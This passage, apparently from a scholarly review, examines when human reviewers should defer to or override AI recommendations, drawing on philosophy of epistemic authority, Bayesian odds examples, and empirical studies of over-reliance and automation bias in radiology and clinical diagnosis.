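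The first premise requires more than a slight advantage. Jäger (2022) remarks in the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority* that we would not normally treat someone who is right 80 per cent of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. If two such people made independent errors on yes-or-no questions, the better one would be right in only about 53 per cent of their disagreements. Many published comparisons of AI tools with doctors show gaps of a few percentage points, and such a gap may vanish or reverse in a particular clinic.

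### Objections to full deference

The second premise is more doubtful. Raz assumes that a reviewer who still disagrees after giving the system extra weight is no more likely to be right than usual. But these are the cases where her reasons against its answer are strongest. If her strong reasons tend to be good ones, she will be wrong less often in these cases than she usually is, and perhaps less often than the system. Raz himself states the argument for cases where "there is no other relevant information available", and most of the objections concern cases where there is some.

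Jäger's first objection is that authorities are not omniscient. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a long flight and calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without explaining. Bocheński eventually did as he was told. Jäger suspects that the instructor never considered the trainee's reasons, which may have been good. When a tool gives an answer without reasons, a reviewer likewise can't tell whether the answer accounts for the reviewer's own reasons.

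In a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited form of full deference against this objection. They argue that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she usually also gains a reason to think that someone better qualified has already evaluated her evidence, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly. Philosophers call such a reason an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. This reply works well for a radiologist's impression of a shadow that the tool has also analysed, but not for something the patient told the radiologist in the corridor, because the tool never received that information.

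Constantin and Grundmann also discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye one evening. A layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees no comet. Constantin and Grundmann accept that the layperson may now weigh what she has seen, but they say the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain, because looking is at least as good a method as calculating. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would also lose her authority on the question if the comet appeared as predicted. Both sides let the layperson count what she sees, so it matters little to a reviewer which side is right about the word "authority". The reviewer needs to find out whether she has evidence about the AI's recommendation that is as good as the layperson's look at the sky.

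Lackey's objections concern bad authorities. According to a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person who defers in the way Zagzebski describes has reason to believe whatever the authority believes. Lackey imagines a churchgoer who has good grounds for treating her pastor as an authority on morals, and who then hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her evidence about men and women, it is rational for her to believe him. Lackey adds that someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge the group's leaders to be her best guides, because the group also shaped the beliefs she uses to judge them.

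Jäger points out that racist leaders are not authorities under a definition that requires authorities to be in a better position to know. This is true but gives followers little help, because they cannot tell that their leaders fail the test. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* (2021) is more practical. Jäger reports that Grundmann thinks laypeople can reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or if the claim conflicts with what is known in another field. Grundmann denies that they can reject a claim just because it seems outrageous, since some outrageous expert judgements are true.

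A reviewer can use some of these tests on an AI recommendation. The symptom checker's suggestion of "hysteria", for example, would fail them. But a tool that outputs only a score or a circle on a scan gives her no reasoning to check for logical mistakes. And if an output merely surprises her, the tool may be right and she may be wrong.

Katherine Dormandy's objection, which Jäger sets out, applies when the authority and the layperson agree. Let *p* be the claim that a spot is malignant, *a* the fact that a reliable tool has marked it, and *r* the ragged edge that the radiologist has seen for herself. Dormandy argues that in many such cases *p* is more probable given both reasons than given the tool's mark alone:

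Pr(*p* | *a* and *r*) > Pr(*p* | *a* alone).

If the radiologist discards *r* because the tool's output already covers it, she ends up less confident than her evidence allows. She also has nothing left to rely on if the tool later turns out to be faulty.

Defenders of full deference answer that the radiologist would be counting the ragged edge twice, since the authority has probably already taken it into account. Jäger replies that learning that an authority believes something partly for a particular reason is itself new evidence. But the radiologist cannot learn this from an opaque tool, because she doesn't know whether it responded to the edge or to something else. She should therefore raise her confidence by less than she would if the edge and the tool's recommendation were wholly separate reasons. Dormandy's point also concerns only how confident the reviewer should be, since a reason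 that supports the recommendation gives her no ground to override it.

The reviewer can also suspend judgement. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts that authorities give pre-emptive reasons but rejects Zagzebski's defence of the idea. As Zagzebski describes his criticism, a person deciding what to believe can suspend judgement, unlike a person deciding whether to sell a share, who must either sell it or keep it. Suspending judgement in some disagreements avoids false beliefs but also means missing some true ones. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that people still do best by following it when it does. This reply is weaker for AI tools that always produce an answer. In practice, a reviewer suspends judgement by ordering another test or consulting a colleague.

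Jäger thinks full deference also misses part of what authorities are for. A good teacher helps pupils see which of their own reasons are sound and does not want them to replace those reasons with "the teacher says so". In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian", after Hobbes, who defended absolute political authority, and contrasts it with the authority of Socrates, who improved people's understanding without handing them answers. A doctor who has to explain a diagnosis to a patient needs some of this understanding, which an AI's output alone does not provide.

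### Lange's alternative

Lackey concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's. Lange (2025) applies this debate to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He accepts that some AI systems may be epistemic authorities, since they put users in a better position to reach the truth, but he argues that the usual objections to full deference are stronger for AI than for people.

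An AI system's statistical success may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Constantin and Grundmann's defence rests on this assumption, which is hard to test when the system is opaque. Lange also argues that people can notice when a human expert hesitates, contradicts herself or ignores the standards of her field, but AI systems lack such signs of failure. (Many tools do give a confidence score, but it helps only if someone has checked how well the scores match the tool's accuracy.) Finally, a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of a human colleague's opinion can usually reconstruct the colleague's reasons, while an opaque tool gives her no reasons to replace her own.

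Lange therefore favours a "total evidence" view, in which the output is a contributory reason that the user combines with her own. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or revisit deference under any of four conditions, and should otherwise defer:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
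- **Conflicting authority:** a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The rule is closer to full deference than the name "total evidence" suggests. When none of the conditions holds, a user who defers makes the same decision as one who lets the output replace her reasons. But Lange's user has to keep looking for exceptions, which he hopes will also protect her skills. Whether she can recognise an exception without an independent check depends on the condition.

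A radiologist can detect some mismatches between how a tool was tested and how she is using it by reading the documentation. For example, it may say that the developer tested the tool only on adults, when her patient is a child. She can't see other mismatches, such as when a new scanner produces images that look the same to a person but have a texture that misleads the tool. The documentation can also describe a different task from hers. The published tests of the bone-age tool, for instance, measured agreement on "normal" or "abnormal" and not on the age itself.

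Recurring errors are harder for the reviewer to detect, because she seldom learns which outputs were wrong, and her disagreement with an output does not show that it was wrong, as with the breast radiologists' "false positives". Evidence of bias usually has to come from someone who tracks outcomes for many patients, so she depends on her employer or the developer to collect it and tell her.

A conflict between authorities is easy to notice, but the reviewer must also judge that the two are about equally reliable. Her own disagreement with the tool does not meet this condition if the tool is clearly more accurate than she is. A second AI tool might seem to meet it, but if both tools learned from the same images and labels, they may agree because they share a flaw.

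Practical understanding helps reviewers most in recognising novel evidence. For this, they need to know what information the system receives, but not how it processes that information. If a tool receives only a CT scan, its recommendation does not take into account what the patient said about an operation last year. Novel evidence is harder to recognise when a system draws on hundreds of administrative records, especially if staff have received little official information about how it produces its scores, as in Allegheny County. A worker may believe she knows something new about a family when the score already reflects it.

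Lange concedes that few current systems will easily meet his standard for an authority, which requires sustained accuracy in the system's domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to detect cases where it is unreliable. In his view, narrow medical imaging tools come closest. His rule therefore places at least as much responsibility on organisations as on the individual reviewer, who cannot carry out continuing checks on her own and often cannot ensure sustained accuracy either.

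### The odds in a disagreement

Neither side of this debate says how strong a reviewer's evidence must be before she should override the AI, but a simple example can show it. Suppose an AI system and a reviewer answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 95 per cent of the time and the reviewer 80 per cent, whichever answer is correct, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 760 cases (0.95 × 0.80), only the AI in 190, only the reviewer in 40, and neither in 10.

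The reviewer and the AI agree in 770 cases, and their shared answer is right in 760 of them, or about 99 per cent. They disagree in 230 cases, and the AI is right in 190 of those, or about 83 per cent. A disagreement should therefore lower the reviewer's confidence in the AI's answer below the usual 95 per cent, but that answer is still much more likely to be right than hers. If she overrides the AI in 23 of the 230 disagreements, chosen at random, she can expect to correct about 4 mistakes and add about 19, so Raz's second premise holds for her.

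The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds. An AI that is right 95 times in 100 has odds of 19 to 1 in favour of its answer. Evidence favours the other answer by, say, 4 to 1 if it is four times as likely to turn up when that answer is correct as when the AI's is. By Bayes' theorem, the reviewer divides the first number by the second:

odds that the AI is right = 19 ÷ (strength of the evidence for the other answer).

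When a reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with the AI, her disagreement is 4 to 1 evidence against its answer. The odds that the AI is right fall to 19 ÷ 4, or 4.75 to 1, which is the 83 per cent found above. If wrongly overriding the AI is as bad as wrongly accepting its answer, she is justified in overriding only when all her evidence favours the other answer by more than 19 to 1. Her own reading contributes 4 to 1, so she needs other evidence worth more than 4.75 to 1.

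Private information can give a reviewer good reason to overrule the AI. Suppose a tool marks a spot on a lung scan as a nodule, and the odds are 19 to 1 that it is right. The radiologist thinks the spot is a scar, but her reading favours a scar by only 4 to 1. She then learns that the patient had surgery on that part of the lung, information the tool did not have. If 30 in 100 patients whose spot is a scar have had such an operation, compared with 3 in 100 whose spot is a nodule, the operation favours a scar by 10 to 1. Combined with her reading, it favours a scar by 40 to 1. The odds are now 40 to 19 in her favour, which is a 68 per cent chance that she is right.

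The surgery alone would not have been enough, because 10 to 1 is less than 19 to 1. If patients with scars are only three times as likely to have had the surgery, not ten, her combined evidence comes to 12 to 1 and the tool's answer remains more probable. Multiplying the two figures would also count the surgery twice if she read the spot as a scar partly because she already knew about the surgery. People seldom have exact numbers for such things, and feeling strongly that a fact matters doesn't tell them how often it occurs with each answer. Evidence on overriding is needed to tell whether real reviewers have information this good.

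The threshold also changes when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the tool rates a lump as benign and the radiologist disagrees, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of cancer. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of cancer exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. She should therefore order one even though the tool is probably right. Her evidence would need to favour cancer by only 1.9 to 1 to justify the biopsy. The breast radiologists who refused to cancel a biopsy because a tool had marked nothing may have reasoned this way.

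The odds that a particular recommendation is right can be much lower than the tool's overall accuracy suggests. Suppose that 10 women in 1,000 have breast cancer, and that a tool gives the right answer for 95 per cent of women with cancer and 95 per cent of women without it. It will mark 9 or 10 of the women with cancer, but also about 50 without it, so only about one in six of its marks is correct. Before a radiologist looks at the image, the odds are therefore about 5 to 1 against a mark being correct, although 95 per cent accuracy might suggest 19 to 1 in its favour. She needs to know how often this kind of output is right in patients like hers, which the overall accuracy figure often doesn't show.

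The example also shows why the number of wrong answers a reviewer accepts is, on its own, a poor measure of their judgement. A reviewer who sensibly follows the AI in all 1,000 cases will accept 50 wrong answers.

### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

In practice, the radiologist's errors and the tool's are unlikely to be independent, because both judgments are based on the same scan. If the developers trained the tool on radiologists' opinions, it may have learned their mistakes. A reviewer who sees the tool's output before forming her own view may also copy its errors without noticing. The table keeps both accuracies fixed and changes only how often both are wrong on the same scan.

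| Errors in 1,000 cases | Both right | Only AI right | Only reviewer right | Both wrong | AI right when they disagree | Answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 760 | 190 | 40 | 10 | 83% | 99% |
| Partly shared | 780 | 170 | 20 | 30 | 89% | 96% |
| Reviewer shares every AI error | 800 | 150 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 94% |

Agreement becomes less reassuring as the reviewer and the AI share more errors. In the last row, an answer they agree on is slightly less reliable than the AI's answers in general, so her agreement is no reason to trust it more. The AI is also right in more of their disagreements, because she catches fewer of its errors. If she misses everything the AI misses, the mistake is hers whenever they differ.

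The AI is right in 950 cases and the reviewer in 800, so the cases in which only the AI is right outnumber those in which only the reviewer is right by 150, however their errors overlap. On yes-or-no questions, this means that whichever of the two is more accurate over a set of cases is also right more often when they disagree in that set. A less accurate reviewer does not change this by making different errors from the AI. With more than two possible answers, as in estimating bone age, both can be wrong when they disagree.

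The radiologist can do better than always following the tool if she finds a smaller set of cases in which she is the more accurate of the two. In an earlier example, a tool is right on 891 of 900 ordinary scans but on only 60 of 100 unusual ones. Suppose the radiologist is right on 80 per cent of both kinds. If their errors on the unusual scans are independent, only the tool is right on 12 of them and only the radiologist on 32, so she is right in 73 per cent of those disagreements. If she follows the tool on ordinary scans and her own judgement on unusual ones, they get 971 scans right, compared with 951 for the tool alone. To gain those 20 scans, she has to recognise which scans are unusual, but she does not have to be better than the tool overall or know how it works.

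This example settles part of the dispute between full deference and total evidence. A reviewer who knows only the two average accuracies should follow the more accurate source every time, as Raz and Zagzebski recommend, and weighing all her evidence would lead her to the same decision. But if she can tell where the system is weak, or has a fact that it lacks, deferring fully means ignoring information that would have made her more accurate.

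### Second opinions

Disagreement between a clinician and an AI system can also prompt someone to gather more evidence. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), which Lange cites as support for a view like his, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that AI provide second opinions in diagnosis, because its opinions are quick and often accurate. The physician in charge can proceed if the AI agrees with her, but if it disagrees, another human gives an opinion. Kempt and Nagel call this the "rule of disagreement" and intend it partly to keep responsibility with people.

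Suppose that the second doctor in the example is also right 80 per cent of the time, makes errors independently of the other two, and does not know what they decided. If she sides with the AI, the odds on its answer return to 19 to 1. If she sides with her colleague, the two doctors' combined evidence against the AI's answer is 16 to 1, and that answer is still right about 54 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote would therefore override an answer that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If she were right 85 per cent of the time, the doctors' answer would be slightly more likely to be right, but two doctors with the same training probably share some errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

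The second doctor contributes much more if she brings new evidence, such as an examination or a test. Suppose a conclusive test is too expensive to use on everyone. If the hospital orders it only when the reviewer and the AI disagree, it will perform 230 tests per 1,000 patients and correct 40 of the AI's 50 errors, about one for every six tests. With the partly shared errors in the table, it would perform 190 tests and correct only 20 errors. Either way, a reviewer who would be wrong to override the AI on her own judgment can still help by showing which cases need a closer look. Testing only when they disagree will still miss the AI's errors that she agrees with.

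In the doctoral thesis *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, Hirmiz (2024) also discusses how clinicians should handle such disagreements. Hirmiz describes an assistive AI system as an "epistemic nudge" rather than the clinician's epistemic superior, peer or inferior. The term suits a tool whose output leads a doctor to look again, but it is less clear how much that output should influence her judgment. To decide that, she still needs to know how often the tool is right, even if she doesn't rank it against herself.

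### Does reliability give the reviewer knowledge?

All these calculations depend on how often the AI is right, and none requires anyone to understand how it works. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek defended this kind of reliance in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper about computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow. Their theory, computational reliabilism, holds that people can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the process that produces them is reliable. Researchers can assess that reliability without following the process by testing its results against known cases, checking whether they stay stable when conditions change, looking at its history of successes and failures, and drawing on experts' knowledge of the field.

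Durán later applied the theory to medical AI with Karin Jongsma. In a summary of their paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticizes the indicators of reliability as still rather unclear. It also stresses Durán and Jongsma's point that a doctor may be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it, because what counts as enough reason to act depends on the situation and the stakes.

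Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, defends reliance on some opaque systems by comparing them with human experts. Most people cannot follow an epidemiologist's or a structural engineer's reasoning, but they still act reasonably when they leave home because a meteorologist predicts a hurricane or accept that a certain level of carbon monoxide is deadly. Ross argues that people want transparency mainly as a sign that a process is trustworthy, so opaque AI may be acceptable if they have another way to establish its trustworthiness.

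Scientists constantly rely on colleagues whose work they could not check, but *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) argues that this differs from relying on an opaque AI system in an important way, because colleagues are answerable for careless or dishonest work. Scientists can therefore trust them in a moral sense, and peer review, training and careful records help keep that trust reasonable. Scientists can also rely on a complicated instrument as long as someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. When a system is opaque even to its makers, Koskinen argues, nobody fills that role in the usual way.

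Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies to Koskinen that science without AI is uncertain too, because any conclusion that goes beyond the observed cases may be wrong. Requiring full transparency before anyone trusts an AI output may therefore be asking too much. This seems right, but accountability is still needed. A hospital can rely on a tool that nobody fully understands, as long as someone is responsible for testing it, monitoring it and withdrawing it if it fails. People who trust a meteorologist benefit from similar arrangements without knowing about them, and a reviewer has good reason to ask whether her tool has them too.

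Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a belief can come from a reliable source and still not be knowledge. In their example, a doctor uses an opaque AI system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The system is reliable, the doctor has evidence that it is, and its prediction is correct. But AI systems sometimes malfunction, the doctor could not tell if this one had, and a mistake would be very serious. Schmidt and her colleagues argue that the doctor's belief is therefore true by luck, and that a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.

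Schmidt and colleagues rely on a version of the safety condition, under which a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. In an old example, someone looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it shows the right time. Her belief is true, but she doesn't know the time, because she would also have believed the clock a minute later, when it was wrong. The doctor's AI system, unlike the stopped clock, usually works. Schmidt and colleagues respond to this difference by assessing safety relative to the doctor's perspective. They argue that, from that perspective, his belief could easily be false despite his evidence that the system is reliable.

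A reliabilist can object that the same argument would imply that doctors don't know things from laboratory results. Doctors can't tell whether an analyser malfunctioned on a particular sample, yet most people would say that they often know a patient's potassium level. Schmidt and her colleagues could reply that laboratories run control samples and repeat implausible results, so a malfunction is less likely to go unnoticed. If so, the doctor's ignorance when using an AI tool comes less from the tool's opacity than from the lack of checks around it, and a hospital could reduce that ignorance by adding checks, without making the tool more transparent.

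A reviewer can account for a possible malfunction when deciding whether to follow the AI. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the AI in the earlier example has broken down and is no better than a coin toss. Its expected accuracy falls from 95 to 94.1 per cent, and the odds that its answer is right fall from 19 to 1 to about 16 to 1, so the reviewer should be only slightly more willing to override it. She might also notice a lasting breakdown. If her errors and the AI's are independent, she would disagree with a working system in 23 per cent of cases and with a broken one in 50 per cent, so in a day of 40 cases she could expect about 20 disagreements instead of 9. She would not notice a fault that affected only an occasional patient, and Schmidt and her colleagues' argument is most persuasive in such cases.

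The dispute over knowledge matters more for what the doctor may tell the patient. If Schmidt and her colleagues are right, he should not say he knows her cancer is likely to return, even when the odds justify offering treatment. He can tell her what the system predicted and, if someone has kept track, how often such predictions have been right in patients like her.

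## What counts as over-reliance, and how common it is

Most experiments measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong recommendations. By that measure, the reviewer in the earlier example, who sensibly follows the AI in all 1,000 cases, over-relies on it 50 times.

### Two senses of over-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, gives the usual definitions. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. They rely appropriately if they can tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

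These definitions judge reliance by its outcome, so a researcher who knows the right answers can measure it by counting cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is stricter, and counts a person as over-relying only if she first gives the right answer, then sees wrong advice and changes her mind. This leaves out mistakes she would have made anyway. It also leaves out every case in which her first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can then tell whether the advice affected her.

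In another sense, a reviewer over-relies when she gives a recommendation more weight than her evidence about it warrants. For example, a job-centre adviser who approves every category the algorithm recommends without opening the file is over-relying even in a week when the algorithm makes no mistakes, although she would get a perfect score on an outcome measure.

Each sense is useful for a different purpose. A patient with a missed cancer is harmed whether or not the radiologist had good reason to trust the tool, so a hospital needs to know how many wrong recommendations its radiologists accept. To tell whether a radiologist judged badly, the hospital also needs to know whether she could have detected the error with the information, skill and time she had.

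### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the outcome definition can mislead researchers about what went wrong. Suppose the same reviewer overrides the AI in a tenth of their disagreements, chosen at random. She makes 65 mistakes, accepting 46 wrong recommendations and rejecting 19 right ones. She would make only 50 if she always followed the AI, so her overrides add mistakes, even though the outcome definition makes over-reliance look like her main problem.

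Guo and colleagues instead define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own first answer:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her first answer).

The benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. A reviewer over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower.

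A reviewer can also follow the AI as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. To separate these problems, Guo and colleagues use four scores. *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score, and *R*₀ is the score from always using the AI or always using the human, whichever is better. *B* is the reviewer's actual score. *Rᵐ* is what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the reviewer does, while still choosing the best cases in which to do so. Then:

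reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀).

The earlier example of a tool that reads ordinary scans well and unusual ones badly illustrates the difference. The tool and the radiologist disagree on about 229 of the 1,000 scans if their errors are independent within each group. The table compares three ways she could handle those disagreements, with rounded figures.

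| What the radiologist does when they disagree | How often she follows the tool | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Scans read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the tool | 100% | 49 | 0 | 951 |
| Follows the tool at random | 81% | 41 | 36 | 922 |
| Follows the tool only on ordinary scans | 81% | 17 | 12 | 971 |

If she always follows the tool, she reads 20 fewer scans correctly than the ideal, entirely because of over-reliance. If she follows it at random 81 per cent of the time, her level of reliance is ideal, but she reads 49 fewer scans correctly than the ideal because she follows the tool on the wrong scans. That is 29 fewer than if she always followed it, yet an outcome measure would show less over-reliance because she accepts fewer wrong recommendations.

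Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own judgements. The participants scored lower than they would have by accepting the AI's answer every time.

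The ideal decision-maker in this method knows how often each source is right on each kind of case. A radiologist who seldom hears about her past mistakes does not know this, so part of her discrimination loss may come from missing information rather than poor judgement. The method also requires a record of the answer each reviewer gave before seeing the AI's.

### Automation bias and its proposed causes

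Automation bias is one explanation for over-reliance. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied automated aids for pilots in the 1990s, described it as using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

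In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong directions when other instruments, which were always accurate, contradicted it. People who worked without the aid did better. This is over-reliance in both senses, because the participants could check the aid conclusively against the other instruments, unlike a radiologist who accepts a mark she has no way of testing.

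Workload is one proposed cause of automation bias. A reviewer who is tired or short of time may accept an output she would otherwise have checked. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* points out that people may rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, not only because they trust it. It also suggests that people check less when their organisation treats a system as authoritative, since this implies that checking is unnecessary.

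People also defer to human authority. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about as much under either label, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to take advice when uncertain.

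Fluent wording could increase over-reliance on text generators, because a confident paragraph may seem better supported than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Fluency can't fully explain over-reliance, since people also accept wrong advice that consists of a single number or category.

A reviewer may also go along with a system to protect herself from blame. If she overrides it and is wrong, the mistake is plainly hers, but if she accepts its mistake, she may hope to share the blame. Yet a clinician may be legally liable either way, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*: for misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, and for disregarding available information if she rejects a right one. Responsibility can also make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found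 fewer errors among participants they held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

Overriding a recommendation also often takes more effort than accepting it, because the reviewer has to justify her decision or supply another answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people in the United States. Each participant checked ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and made some wrong. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower.

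### Errors that reviewers could have found

Participants in this experiment could check every figure against its source table, which was on the same screen. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as a mistyped digit, and about 77 per cent of those where the AI had supposedly taken a figure from the wrong year or category. Even with the answers in front of them, they missed roughly one in five of these simple errors, which suggests over-reliance, or at least carelessness.

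Participants caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. The rules were on the screen, but participants also had to know how to apply them. In one table, only 21 per cent accepted the AI's figure, which was right, but recognising that required knowing the difference between two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. The same lack of knowledge led people to accept wrong figures and reject a right one, so making them more suspicious would not have solved the problem. Everyone in the experiment saw an AI figure, so it is unclear how many would have misapplied the rules without one.

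Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no difference, contrary to what Beck and colleagues expected. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect either. Attitudes mattered more. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so the time a reviewer takes may reveal little about whether she has noticed a problem.

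Physicians are better prepared to find errors in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three patients. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

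Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored an average of 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group. If they matched the other group's average on the three patients with sound advice, they were right in about 62 per cent of the cases with flawed advice. They would then have usually reached the right diagnosis despite the errors, but much less often than with better advice.

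The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The physicians could also consult their usual reference sources. If they were able to identify the errors, many of them gave the recommendations more weight than they deserved. However, the trial had no group without AI advice, so some of the difference may be due to good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other.

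*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant judged 21 AI recommendations, 10 right and 11 wrong, each for a different fictional patient. After each decision, they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50 per cent) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16 per cent). These figures count 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those answers, participants accepted 52 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13 per cent of the right ones.

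The participants judged 66 per cent of the recommendations correctly. Accepting every one would have been right 48 per cent of the time and rejecting every one 52 per cent, so they were not accepting recommendations blindly. They also reported about 0.8 points less trust, on a seven-point scale, in the wrong recommendations before they learned which ones were wrong. Still, they accepted about two-thirds of all the recommendations, even though they could see from the feedback that the system was often wrong.

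It is uncertain whether the participants, most of them nurses, could have found more of the errors. Choudhury and colleagues wrote cases about common conditions that should not have required specialist knowledge, and a physician checked them. But they did not test whether participants could diagnose the patients unaided, and they caution that their results do not show that anyone recognised an error before accepting it. The difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations was larger among participants with more than ten years' experience, and smaller for cases that participants found difficult. These exploratory findings are what one would expect if people accepted many of the errors because they couldn't recognise them.

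### Errors in medical images

Mammograms are harder to check than company tables, because a radiologist who looks again at the same image may still be unsure. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

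Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the AI suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent, and for very experienced ones, 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

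The very experienced radiologists' results suggest that someone with enough skill could detect many of the AI's errors. The experiment does not show how many the less experienced radiologists could have detected. The researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they had not compared these results with radiologists' performance without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50 per cent of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions helped them about as much as wrong ones harmed them. If they would have rated 75 per cent correctly, the wrong suggestions account for nearly all of the difference between their accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones.

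These results also illustrate the problem that Guo and colleagues identified. The percentages imply that an inexperienced radiologist rated about 25 of the last 40 mammograms correctly, but would have rated 28 correctly by accepting every suggestion. She appears to have relied on the system far too much if we look only at the 12 wrong suggestions, but she lost more by departing from the right ones than she gained by correcting the wrong ones. A very experienced radiologist rated about 28 or 29 correctly, about as many as the system.

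*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, provides the missing comparison for errors of omission, because the same readers read the same mammograms with and without AI. The study tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the 60 cases included 14 in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

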